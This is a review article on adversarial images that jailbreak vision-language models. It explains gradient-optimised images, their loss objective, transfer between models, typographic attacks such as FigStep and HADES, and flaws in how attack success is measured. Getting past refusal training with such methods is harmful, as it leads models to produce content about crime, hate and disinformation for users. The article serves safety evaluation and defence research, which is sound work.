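# Adversarial images that draw harmful responses from vision-language models, and the gaps in safety datasets

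## How vision-language models read images and how their safety is tested

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to ask about photographs, charts, screenshots and scanned documents. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime. Some images lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and researchers call such an image a jailbreak. To measure how often this happens, researchers run the model on a safety dataset, which is a collection of harmful requests, and count the harmful answers. If the dataset leaves out a kind of harm, the measured rate will not include it, even if the model readily produces it.

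### From pixels to the language model

Most vision-language models join three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. In Gemma 3, for example, a family of openly released models from Google, each image enters at 896 by 896 pixels and the model divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). This gives a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows in the context of the whole picture. The model then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16-by-16 grid, so 256 vectors represent the image and each covers a square 56 pixels wide.

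Gemma 3's image encoder, SigLIP, learned from images paired with their captions, so its vectors tend to reflect what a picture shows, including any words large enough to read. Images must be resized to fit the encoder's fixed input size. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that resizing can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, and describes an optional remedy that cuts a large picture into crops and encodes each separately.

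A language model cannot use these image vectors directly. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. The connector converts the image vectors to the same length as the token vectors, which is 2,560 numbers in the Gemma 3 model that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines. In Gemma 3 the connector is a single linear projection. *PaliGemma* (2024) explains that such a layer makes the dimensions match so that the model can join the two sequences end to end. The language model then reads 256 image vectors and the words of the prompt as one input, and writes its answer one token at a time.

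Word vectors come from a finite table, whereas small changes to an image's pixels produce small changes in its vectors. An attacker can therefore adjust the pixels until a harmful answer becomes more probable.

Designs vary around this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one vector, and the model also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Gemma 4 lets the number of image tokens vary, with caps from 70 to 1,120 (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and passes pixel patches straight to the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares this design with the usual one.

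The order of training matters more for safety than these details do. The Qwen team started from a finished language model, trained only the connector at first, and then trained all three parts together. Many other developers have also started from a trained language model, often one that could already refuse harmful requests.

### Refusal training, and what images do to it

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict likely next words, an objective that does not favour refusing harmful requests. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods that developers most used at the time to change this. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with the answers developers want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts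 the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Either method teaches the model to refuse if the example answers or the preferences favour refusal.

Most safety training examples have been text, because language models came first. Curated image safety datasets are also expensive, and Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, point to the annotation and computing they require. The hope was that models trained to refuse harmful text requests would also refuse harmful requests that came with an image, but the earlier open models did this poorly.

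Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, tested whether harmful training data explained the loss of safety. They took LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with strong refusal training, and trained it on a standard vision-language dataset from which they had removed unsafe text and images. On text-only tests, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On tests with images, the share was 96.2%, with no earlier figure for comparison because the original model could not take images. The refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%. The model seems to have become less likely to refuse in general, and cleaning the data did not prevent this.

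Further training on text did little to reduce harmful responses on image tests. Using a second model, Lee and colleagues compared training on two sets of safety preferences. The text-only set lowered the rate of harmful responses on image tests from 95.4% to 90.8%, while a set with both images and text lowered it to 14.0%. The second set also raised refusals of harmless requests from 14.4% to 42.0%.

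These tests used different requests for text and for images, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the picture itself. Liu and colleagues held the requests fixed. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much-studied open model, 1,110 malicious questions that a reader could answer without the accompanying picture. With the question alone, 1.91% of responses were unsafe. With the original, harmless picture the figure was 61.53%, and with a blank image it was still 56.87%. Most of the increase therefore came from the presence of an image rather than its content. They argue that any image moves the model's internal state away from the region where it learned to refuse. As evidence, they shifted the state back during use, without retraining, and the unsafe rate fell to 3.15%. Adding an image had a much smaller effect on their second dataset, a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the web, where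 the same model's unsafe rate rose from 12.73% to 21.52%.

Newer models behave better, though not uniformly. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful requests, presenting each request with different kinds of image and with none. Five models refused more than 90% of the direct requests whatever the image. Adding a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9% but raised the small Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to 95.6%. Refusal mostly followed the wording of the request. When the text was neutral and a photograph conveyed the harm, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models. They ranged from 62% to 100% when the image instead contained the harmful request in writing. The same reliance on text appeared in the four models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, meaning that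 vision was not added to a finished language model.

A blank image, though irrelevant to the request, can also make a model refuse more often, the opposite of the effect that Liu and colleagues found. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white canvas to harmless questions on sensitive topics. One commercial model's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, another's barely changed, and three open models showed no such increase. On harmful requests, the canvas lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5 to 18 percentage points in the models that reacted to it.

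### Who attacks, and with what access

Qi and colleagues explain that in computer security, jailbreaking means exploiting a flaw in a restricted device, such as a locked phone, to escape its restrictions. For language models, the word came to mean getting around refusal training. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of the term, nearly all of which depend on a specially crafted prompt. An image jailbreak is an image that makes a model give a harmful response it would otherwise refuse. If the model would have answered anyway, the image didn't cause the failure, and a test that doesn't check for this will wrongly attribute existing failures to the attack.

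Attackers with white-box access to a model have its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the probability of a given answer. Attackers with black-box access see only the model's answers. They may develop an image using another model and try it on the target, or question the target many times and estimate from its answers which changes help. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, while users of a commercial service normally have only black-box access.

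Attackers also differ in whether they are the model's user or a third party. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and supplies both the image and the request to get a harmful answer. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a different case, in which a third party plants an altered image on a web page or in a message, and the victim is the user who asks an assistant about it. The image has to keep the assistant's answers plausible, or the victim will notice. This is a form of prompt injection and needs different tests and datasets. The subject here is only attacks by the user.

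### A safety test in four steps

Tests of image jailbreaks share a common shape, which Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, set out as a sequence of four steps.

1. The testers choose a set of harmful requests. Weng and colleagues took 200 written requests from HarmBench, an existing test set.
2. They apply an attack to each request, which may add an altered image or move part of the request into a picture. *MMJ-Bench* compares six such attacks.
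3. They give the resulting image and text to the model and record its response.
4. A judge decides whether the response is harmful. The judge may be a person, another model or a fixed rule.

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge counts the response as a success for the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation that keeps the four steps apart. Let P₁ to Pₙ be the requests, τ the attack, L the model and J the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Then

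ASR(τ) = (1/n) × [ J(L(τ(P₁)); P₁) + … + J(L(τ(Pₙ)); Pₙ) ]

The judge is given the response together with the original request P, because the attacked version may look harmless. When τ changes nothing, the result is the no-attack baseline, the rate at which the model gives harmful answers to unaltered requests.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 requests. It gives harmful responses to 10 of them (5%) when they are sent as plain text, 30 (15%) when a harmless picture is attached, and 110 (55%) when the attack image is attached. Reporting only the 55% would overstate the attack's own effect, which is 40 percentage points (55 minus 15). The 10-point rise from 5% to 15% comes from the presence of an image, and a test without the harmless picture would wrongly attribute it to the attack. If a model became stricter when it received an image, the same omission would make the attack look weaker than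 it is.

The difference is a net figure. The 110 successes may include 90 requests that the model refused with the harmless picture and 20 that it answered harmfully with both pictures, while another 10 requests went from a harmful answer to a refusal. Only the 90 fit the definition of an image jailbreak, and finding them requires comparing the two results for each request.

Qi and colleagues reported a baseline of this kind. They gave MiniGPT-4 40 harmful instructions, first with an ordinary picture and then with optimised images. They sampled ten responses to each instruction and judged them by hand. The rates below are for the image they optimised without limiting how much it could visibly change.

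| Kind of request | Ordinary image | Optimised image | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 52.3 |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 42.2 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 33.9 |
| Hostility to humanity as a whole | 20.0% | 63.3% | 43.3 |

Under attack, the model gave harmful answers most often for disinformation, but it already did so almost half the time without an attack. The adversarial image made the largest difference for attacks on identity groups. The sample is small, with 40 instructions over four categories, and the model is an early one with weak refusals, so the table is better evidence that tests need a baseline than of how models behave today.

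The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Qi and colleagues averaged over their ten responses. Other testers draw many responses to a request, pick the one that looks most harmful and judge only that, a practice that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish from judging a single response. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request one time in ten, a single attempt succeeds with probability 10%, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

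Even when the baseline and the number of attempts are reported, an attack success rate is an average over a chosen set of requests, and it counts only the responses that one judge labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the requests as a stand-in for the wider range of things attackers might want, and the judge's rulings as a stand-in for correct ones. Either stand-in can be poor. In *MMJ-Bench*, a single attack on a single model scored 84% with GPT-4 as judge and 50.5% with a classifier made for the purpose. To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know which requests were in the set and which harmful responses the judge could recognise.

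## Images optimised against a model, and how they differ from text attacks

An optimised image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has adjusted, step by step, to make harmful output more probable. Some look like random noise, and others like an ordinary photograph with faint speckles. Making one requires white-box access to at least one model.

### The objective

The attacker begins with pairs of harmful prompts and the responses they want the model to give. The task is then to find one image that makes all of those responses probable. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, state this as a quantity to minimise, called the loss. Written as a sum, it is

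L(x) = Σₘ Σₙ −log pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, x)

Here x is the image, qₙ is the nth prompt and rₙ is the response the attacker wants to that prompt. The index m runs over the one or more models under attack. The term pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, x) is the probability that model m outputs exactly rₙ when given the prompt and the image. The models' weights stay fixed, and only x changes.

The negative logarithm turns each probability into a penalty, which is largest for the responses that the model is still unlikely to give. A response with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

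Since a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.36 and a penalty of 1.02. Each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier tokens of the wanted response, which limits what the optimised image can make the model do.

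The loss adds up over many prompts, so an image that works for only one of them is not enough. Researchers call an image universal if it draws harmful answers to many requests, including ones the attacker did not use to make it. To test this, they try the finished image on prompts they had set aside. They also have to judge the model's answers, since a low loss shows only that the chosen responses became more probable.

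### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Every calculation between the pixels and the probability of a response is smooth enough to differentiate. Backpropagation, the method developers use to train a model's weights, can therefore also calculate, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker nudges all the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the gaps between them are small enough that the attacker can treat the values as continuous.

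Text does not allow small steps of this kind. An attacker can calculate how the loss would change if a token's vector moved slightly, but the moved vector will almost never match an entry in the model's table, and a user can only enter tokens from that table. Text attacks therefore use the slopes to pick replacement tokens that might help, then test them and keep the ones that work. The best-known such method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023), searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request.

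Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack directly on MiniGPT-4. They gave the text attack the same objective, the same examples and 32 token positions, the number an image takes up in that model. The text search used about 12 times as much computation, but its loss stayed above that of the image attack, even when the image could differ only slightly from an ordinary photograph.

The text attack also drew fewer harmful answers. On requests for attacks on identity groups, it succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the strongest image, and on disinformation, 68.9% compared with 91.1%. On violence and crime, it succeeded only 24.0% of the time, whereas the model gave harmful answers 50.1% of the time with an ordinary picture and no attack. Part of that drop may come from having no image at all, because the text attack replaced the picture.

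Qi and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that attacking through images is easier, and that better text search methods might narrow the gap. Their text attack used a search method older than GCG, which appeared shortly after the first version of their paper. The comparison is therefore good evidence that images were easier to optimise than text with the tools of early 2023, but weaker evidence about later tools.

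### Harms that the attacker's examples did not include

Qi and colleagues optimised an image on 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They adjusted the image to make each sentence more probable, without pairing the sentences with prompts. Their most surprising finding was that the image also made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions that had nothing to do with those sentences.

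Two of the four categories in the test of MiniGPT-4, identity attacks and hostility to humanity, were close to the 66 sentences. The other two, disinformation and violence/crime, were not, but harmful answers still rose by 42 and 34 percentage points respectively when there was no limit on how visibly the image could be changed. With the tightest limit tested, the rise was still 30 points for violence/crime but only 10 for disinformation. The model's identity attacks also covered groups that the 66 sentences did not mention, including religious minorities and people with disabilities.

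A larger automated test had similar results. Qi and colleagues used the 1,225 most challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. A classifier found at least one of six kinds of offensive language in 34.8% of the model's outputs with an ordinary image and in 66.0% with the optimised one. Attacks on identity groups, which the 66 sentences resembled most, rose from 2.7% to 17.4% of outputs, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%.

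Qi and colleagues explain the spread by comparing their attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input and leaving its weights alone. Prompt tuning can have much the same effect as retraining the model on a few examples. On this account, the image makes the model more likely to write harmful text in general, rather than storing 66 sentences for it to repeat. The instruction then determines which harmful text the model writes. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the results.

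A tester therefore needs much more data than an attacker. The attacker needs only enough examples to change the model's general behaviour, and 66 were enough here, but a tester who wants to know what the attack makes possible needs requests from every kind of harm that might follow. If the tester's safety dataset covered only attacks on identity groups, as most of the attacker's own examples did, the test would show that the attack works, with a rate of 78.5%. It would give no figure for disinformation or violence, where the rates under attack were even higher. The tester could not work out which categories were missing from knowing exactly how the attacker made the image.

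MiniGPT-4 had weak refusals to begin with, so even a weak attack may have been enough to change its behaviour across many topics. But Qi and colleagues also found a large effect in one better-defended model, a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2 Chat, whose offensive outputs on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. That test measures offensive language, not compliance with requests, so it only partly supports the finding about other kinds of harm.

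### An objective that starts from harmless text

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identified a weakness in the usual objective. The attacker calculates the probability of each token in a harmful sentence given the tokens before it, and in a hateful sentence those are often already hateful. The image then has to help the model continue in the same tone, which is easier than making it begin. Kim and colleagues suspected that images made this way would do little to make a model comply with a politely worded request it would normally refuse.

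They first measured how often a harmful opening led to harmful text without any attack. They gave two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an ordinary image and made each answer begin with a phrase from RealToxicityPrompts. The models produced almost no harmful continuations when the phrase was nearly free of offensive language, but about 20% of continuations were harmful on average when it was highly offensive. Some of the usual objective's success could therefore come from the example sentences themselves.

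The examples also differed from the requests in common test sets. One classifier scored 75.0% of the 66 sentences from Qi and colleagues as openly offensive, compared with 1.5% of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. The AdvBench figure is low because a request for help with a crime need not contain offensive words.

With the Benign-to-Toxic objective, the attacker takes a harmless phrase and optimises the image so that an offensive word becomes the likely next token, even though nothing in the phrase leads up to it. Kim and colleagues used 71 harmless phrases and 132 offensive target words. They combined this objective with the older one and its 66 sentences, because the older one helps the model continue fluently once it has begun. In InstructBLIP, too much weight on the new objective made the answers less coherent.

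The table shows the share of AdvBench requests for which each of four judges counted the response as harmful. The first two judges score offensive language. Llama Guard 3 classifies responses as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

| Model and judge | Ordinary image | Older objective | Benign-to-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Perspective API | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
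| InstructBLIP, Detoxify | 0.6% | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| InstructBLIP, Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| InstructBLIP, GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Perspective API | 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Detoxify | 0.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard 3 | 16.9% | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |

The new objective did better according to every judge. The gains under Perspective API and Detoxify are hard to interpret, however, because the attack optimised the image to make the model produce offensive words, which are what these two classifiers detect. A model could score highly on them without helping anyone commit a crime. The gains under Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o are better evidence that the model had become more likely to comply, and they were large in LLaVA-1.5.

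Results on RealToxicityPrompts only partly support the explanation. Most of its prompts are already offensive, so the older objective should do nearly as well as the new one. On LLaVA-1.5 it did, with 63.8% against the new objective's 64.2% by Perspective API, but on InstructBLIP it reached 51.6% against 75.0%.

Kim and colleagues also combined their images with a GCG text string. On AdvBench, replacing the older kind of image with the new kind raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 37.1% to 61.5%. The same change made almost no difference on InstructBLIP, where the older kind of image and the string had already reached 81.9%.

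For testers, the main consequence is that the attacker's examples can look even less like the resulting harm. A few hundred short phrases, words and sentences, none of them requests, led to more harmful answers on sets of requests about crime, weapons and fraud. The choice of test requests also matters, because a tester who used only openly offensive prompts would have seen little difference between the two objectives on LLaVA-1.5.

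### Whether an optimised image works on other models

An attacker with only black-box access to a commercial service can use an optimised image only if it transfers, meaning it also works on models other than the one it was made for. There was reason to expect transfer, since researchers had shown for years that images made to fool one classifier often fool others, and Zou and colleagues had reported that text strings found on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

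Early results on whether images transfer between models were mixed. Qi and colleagues optimised images on each of three models and tried them on the other two. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of offensive outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. They made several images for each model and reported the strongest result for each pair, which favours the attack. The test also counted offensive language in continuations of already offensive text, so it did not show that an image made a second model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

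Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger study with a stricter measure, using more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. Most came from the Prismatic family, whose members differ in known ways. For example, two models may share a language model but have different vision encoders. This let the researchers check which shared parts, if any, helped an image transfer.

They also used three sets of prompts and responses:

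- AdvBench supplied 416 pairs for making images and 104 for testing them. Its wanted responses all follow one formula, agreeing to the request and restating it.
- A set that they edited by hand from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers had the same number of pairs and more varied responses.
- A generated set had 48,000 pairs for making images and 12,000 for testing. They drew up a list of 51 harmful topics, had one language model write prompts for each and had another write the responses.

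Claude 3 Opus scored how far each answer was both harmful and of practical use for the harmful goal. The attack's success was measured by comparing the score with the optimised image to the score with the starting image, so a model that already gave harmful answers would not count as a success.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against each of 30 models individually, and the attack always worked on the target model. It worked about as quickly on models whose language model had received refusal training as on the rest. The images had almost no effect on any other model, whether or not it shared a vision encoder or language model with the target, and regardless of which set of examples the attacker used. They then optimised single images on groups of eight models at once. When tested on held-out prompts, each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking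 eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

The next experiment tested easier cases, using four models that had started from the same encoder, language model and connector and differed only in how much extra training data each had seen. An image made on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the first model itself was about 87.5%.

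Other small differences between models also weakened or stopped transfer. An image made on one model became less effective as that model was trained further. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the roughly 30% without an attack. Transfer failed completely between two models that differed only in whether the connector was first trained alone or was trained with the language model from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes image information to the language model.

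An attacker with many near-copies of the target can do better. An image optimised on eight models that were each very similar to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack. The exception was again the model with the separate first stage of training, which no image affected. "Very similar" is not precisely defined, so it is hard to say in advance which pairs of models are at risk. A company that releases an open model and also sells a version with slightly more training might be at risk.

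Zou and colleagues had used AdvBench to find text strings that transferred to commercial models, but images optimised on the same prompts and responses did not transfer. The choice of examples is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for text is not settled either, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite a later paper by Meade and colleagues, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images are impossible. Despite serious effort, they achieved transfer only between closely related models, but they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate attacks.

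### Whether the number of possible images explains this

One explanation that Schaeffer and colleagues offer is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. They compare the number of possible text strings with the number of possible images. A GCG string has 20 tokens, and a generous estimate of the vocabulary is 160,000 tokens, so the number of possible strings is

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

which they round to 10¹⁰⁰. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values for each pixel, or 786,432 values in all, and each can take 256 levels. The number of possible images is

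256⁷⁸⁶'⁴³² ≈ 10¹'⁹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which they round to 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Qi and colleagues made a similar estimate for the smaller images in MiniGPT-4 and arrived at about 10³⁶²'⁵⁰⁷, against 10¹²⁸ for a text of the same length in tokens.

There are so many possible images that a great many of them probably make any given model produce the responses the attacker wants. Most of these may depend on details of that one model. The optimisation stops at the first one it reaches, and the objective does not favour images that also work on other models. This would explain why every attack succeeded quickly and why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one. There are far fewer possible text strings, so an attacker who finds one that works may be more likely to have found a weakness that many models share.

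These figures do not prove the explanation, because they count all possible images rather than the ones that would work. The model also treats most of the 10¹'⁹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ images as nearly identical. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer, even though classifiers take the same kind of input, with just as many pixels to vary. The number of possible images therefore can't be the whole reason, and something about how vision-language models combine images with text probably matters too.

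Qi and colleagues found some evidence that optimised images rely on fine detail. They added noise to their images, then used an image generator to restore a clean picture. For the image with no limit on visible change, the rate of offensive outputs fell from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, slightly below the rate with an ordinary image. The process removed less of the effect from the most tightly limited image, for which the rate fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%.

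If too much freedom is part of the problem, limiting the images an attack can produce should help them transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested trying this.

### A later attack that does transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report success with an attack of this kind called UltraBreak. It restricts the optimisation to smoother patterns that still work when the picture changes a little. It also rewards answers that are close in meaning to the wanted response, whereas earlier attacks required the exact words. They claim that a single image optimised on one open model draws harmful answers to many requests from other models.

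The main image was optimised on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested on five other open models: Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. On AdvBench, the average share of harmful answers from these five rose from 5.96% without an attack to 52.19% with the image. The rise was smaller on two test sets made for vision-language models because the starting rates were higher: from 40.57% to 71.05% on SafeBench and from 35.10% to 58.50% on MM-SafetyBench. The SafeBench figures exclude legal, financial and health advice, since models may differ on whether answers to such questions are harmful, and including them could have inflated the success rate.

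Results on commercial models were weaker. Three small models showed a modest average rise, and two larger ones showed no consistent increase. Cui and colleagues think this is because the larger models were much bigger than the one they used to make the image. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved when the model used to make the image was larger or the target was smaller.

Their scoring is strict enough to take the claim of transfer seriously. They judged answers with a HarmBench classifier, whose instructions exclude vague answers and answers that only discuss the request. Scores on a second measure, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is, also rose on every model they reported. Niu and colleagues' earlier claim of transfer was much easier to doubt because they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

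UltraBreak rewords the request as well as adding an image, so a comparison with the original request measures both changes together. Cui and colleagues also tested the attack without the image, which lets us separate the two effects for four of the models. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Original request | Altered text, no image | Altered text and optimised image |
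|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.00% | 0.38% | 35.77% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.35% | 91.15% | 92.88% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.12% | 2.12% | 30.00% |

LLaVA-1.6 has the highest success rate in the last column, but the altered text accounts for nearly all of it, and the image adds less than two percentage points. On the other three models, the image accounts for most of the increase, adding between 28 and 62 points, which is evidence of transfer.

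A test with the altered text and an ordinary picture would have been useful, since any image can change how often a model refuses. Cui and colleagues' results with another image, made without their restrictions on its patterns, partly substitute for this test. With that image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful answers to only 2.31% of requests, so the presence of a picture alone seems unlikely to explain the 35.77%.

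UltraBreak's results do not contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested the standard objective with unaltered prompts, mostly on the Prismatic models, and scored how useful the answers were to an attacker. Cui and colleagues used a different attack, different models and a judge that answers yes or no. Both papers reported a rate without the attack, so each result can be compared with its own baseline, but the percentages are not comparable between papers. The two papers do not show how UltraBreak would have scored in the earlier study.

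Cui and colleagues found the same failure to transfer in an older attack, which optimises an image and a text string together. It succeeded on 70.00% of AdvBench requests on the model used to make it, but averaged 5.19% on the five other models, no better than no attack. This failure appears common among attacks that use the standard objective, though at least one different objective can partly overcome it on open models of moderate size.

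A possible reason is visible in the images. The optimised image had no visible structure without the restrictions, but patterns resembling letters appeared when they were applied, even though the objective included nothing about writing. Cui and colleagues argue that vision-language models from different developers all learn to read text in pictures, so letter-like shapes affect many of them in similar ways. An attacker can also exploit this shared ability by putting readable words directly in a picture, which requires no optimisation and no access to any model's weights.

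## Images that carry the meaning of a harmful request

Some adversarial images convey part of a harmful request through content that a person could also recognise, such as a written phrase or a pictured weapon, so the accompanying text can look harmless. Anyone who can send an image to a commercial service can try this attack, but it succeeds only if the model interprets the image correctly and does not refuse. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the model refused or that it failed to interpret the image.

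### Where the harmful meaning sits

An image can convey the harmful meaning through written words, either a whole request or a single harmful term. It can also show objects that the text prompt refers to without naming. In other cases, the image shows nothing harmful, and the model infers the missing idea from the context.

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested several images whose harmful meaning the model has to infer. In some, a harmless object or word replaces a harmful one, but the scene still suggests the original. In others, the picture is a riddle whose answer is the harmful idea. They also tested a visual cipher, which represents the words of a request as symbols and supplies a key. The cipher is closest to an image of words, because the model can recover the exact wording from it.

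Models need different abilities depending on where the harmful meaning is located, and a model that reads well may still be poor at riddles. A test that uses only one kind of image will provide little evidence about how a model handles the others.

### FigStep, query-related images and HADES

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) attacked vision-language models by putting a harmful request in an image as plain text and adding a written instruction that sounds harmless. They tested six open models on SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful questions they made. They tried each question five times, judged the answers by hand, and counted a success if any of the five answers was prohibited. The average success rate was 44.8% when they asked the questions in text and 82.5% with FigStep.

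Strong refusal training in text did not prevent this. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2 Chat went from answering 23.8% of the questions to answering 82.6%. Another version, built on a language model with weaker safety training, rose only from 83.4% to 85.2% because it already answered most of the questions.

FigStep also rewords the request, so the image may not be responsible for the whole increase. Gong and colleagues tested this on 50 of the questions by putting all of FigStep's wording, including the part normally shown in the picture, into the text prompt. The success rate was 60% on LLaVA-1.5 and 30% on the LLaMA-2 version of MiniGPT-4, compared with 92% and 90% when the harmful words were in the image. Moving the words into the picture added 32 and 60 percentage points. The wording also mattered, since the rates were 0% and 26% when the picture showed the original question and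 the text just asked for an answer.

MM-SafetyBench, a test set from the same period, extended the idea to depicted objects with its query-related images. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of these images: a generated picture related to the request, a picture of its harmful keywords, and the two joined together. HADES, an attack from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024), also removes the harmful part of a request from the text and conveys it through the "less-aligned image side" of the model.

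These older attacks succeed less often on newer models. Azulay and colleagues ran them on six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, with up to five attempts per request. HADES's success rate averaged about 13% and FigStep's about 22%, with FigStep ranging from under 4% on one model to nearly 50% on another. FigStep's drop from 82.5% can't be attributed entirely to better safety training, because the requests and the judging also differed.

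The same tests suggest that how often a model refuses depends partly on whether an image conveys harm through written words or through what it depicts. On all six models, MM-SafetyBench's generated pictures drew more harmful answers than its pictures of keywords, averaging about 25% compared with 16%. This fits what Li and colleagues found earlier, that models refuse more often when an image contains a harmful request in writing than when a photograph conveys the harm.

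### Why refusal learned from text may not carry over

The usual explanation is that models learned to refuse harmful requests from text examples, and that this training only partly extends to the same requests in images. Gong and colleagues argue that training a model to connect images with language gives it the meaning of an image without the restrictions that apply to text. They compared models' internal states for harmless and prohibited questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when asked in text but overlapped when written in an image. This evidence is limited because it comes from two-dimensional plots of questions on three topics, and a third model showed no separation even for text.

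Li and colleagues searched ten models for individual neurons that made a refusal more likely. For harmful text, they found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total. Setting these neurons to their average activity on safe requests lowered the refusal rate for direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average.

The same search using harmful pictures and neutral text found no more than nine neurons in any model. Resetting them reduced refusals on images similar to those used in the search, but had no consistent effect on a separate set of images. But resetting the neurons found with text lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. Models therefore seem to refuse harmful pictures partly through the mechanism they use for harmful text. That would also explain why they refuse harmful words written in an image more reliably than harmful photographs.

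This evidence has gaps. Li and colleagues intervened only in the language model, so they could have missed a safety mechanism in the vision encoder. They also searched for single neurons, so they would have missed a mechanism spread thinly across many. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in that search. In some models, resetting the text neurons mostly removed stock refusal phrases and had less effect on whether the model declined.

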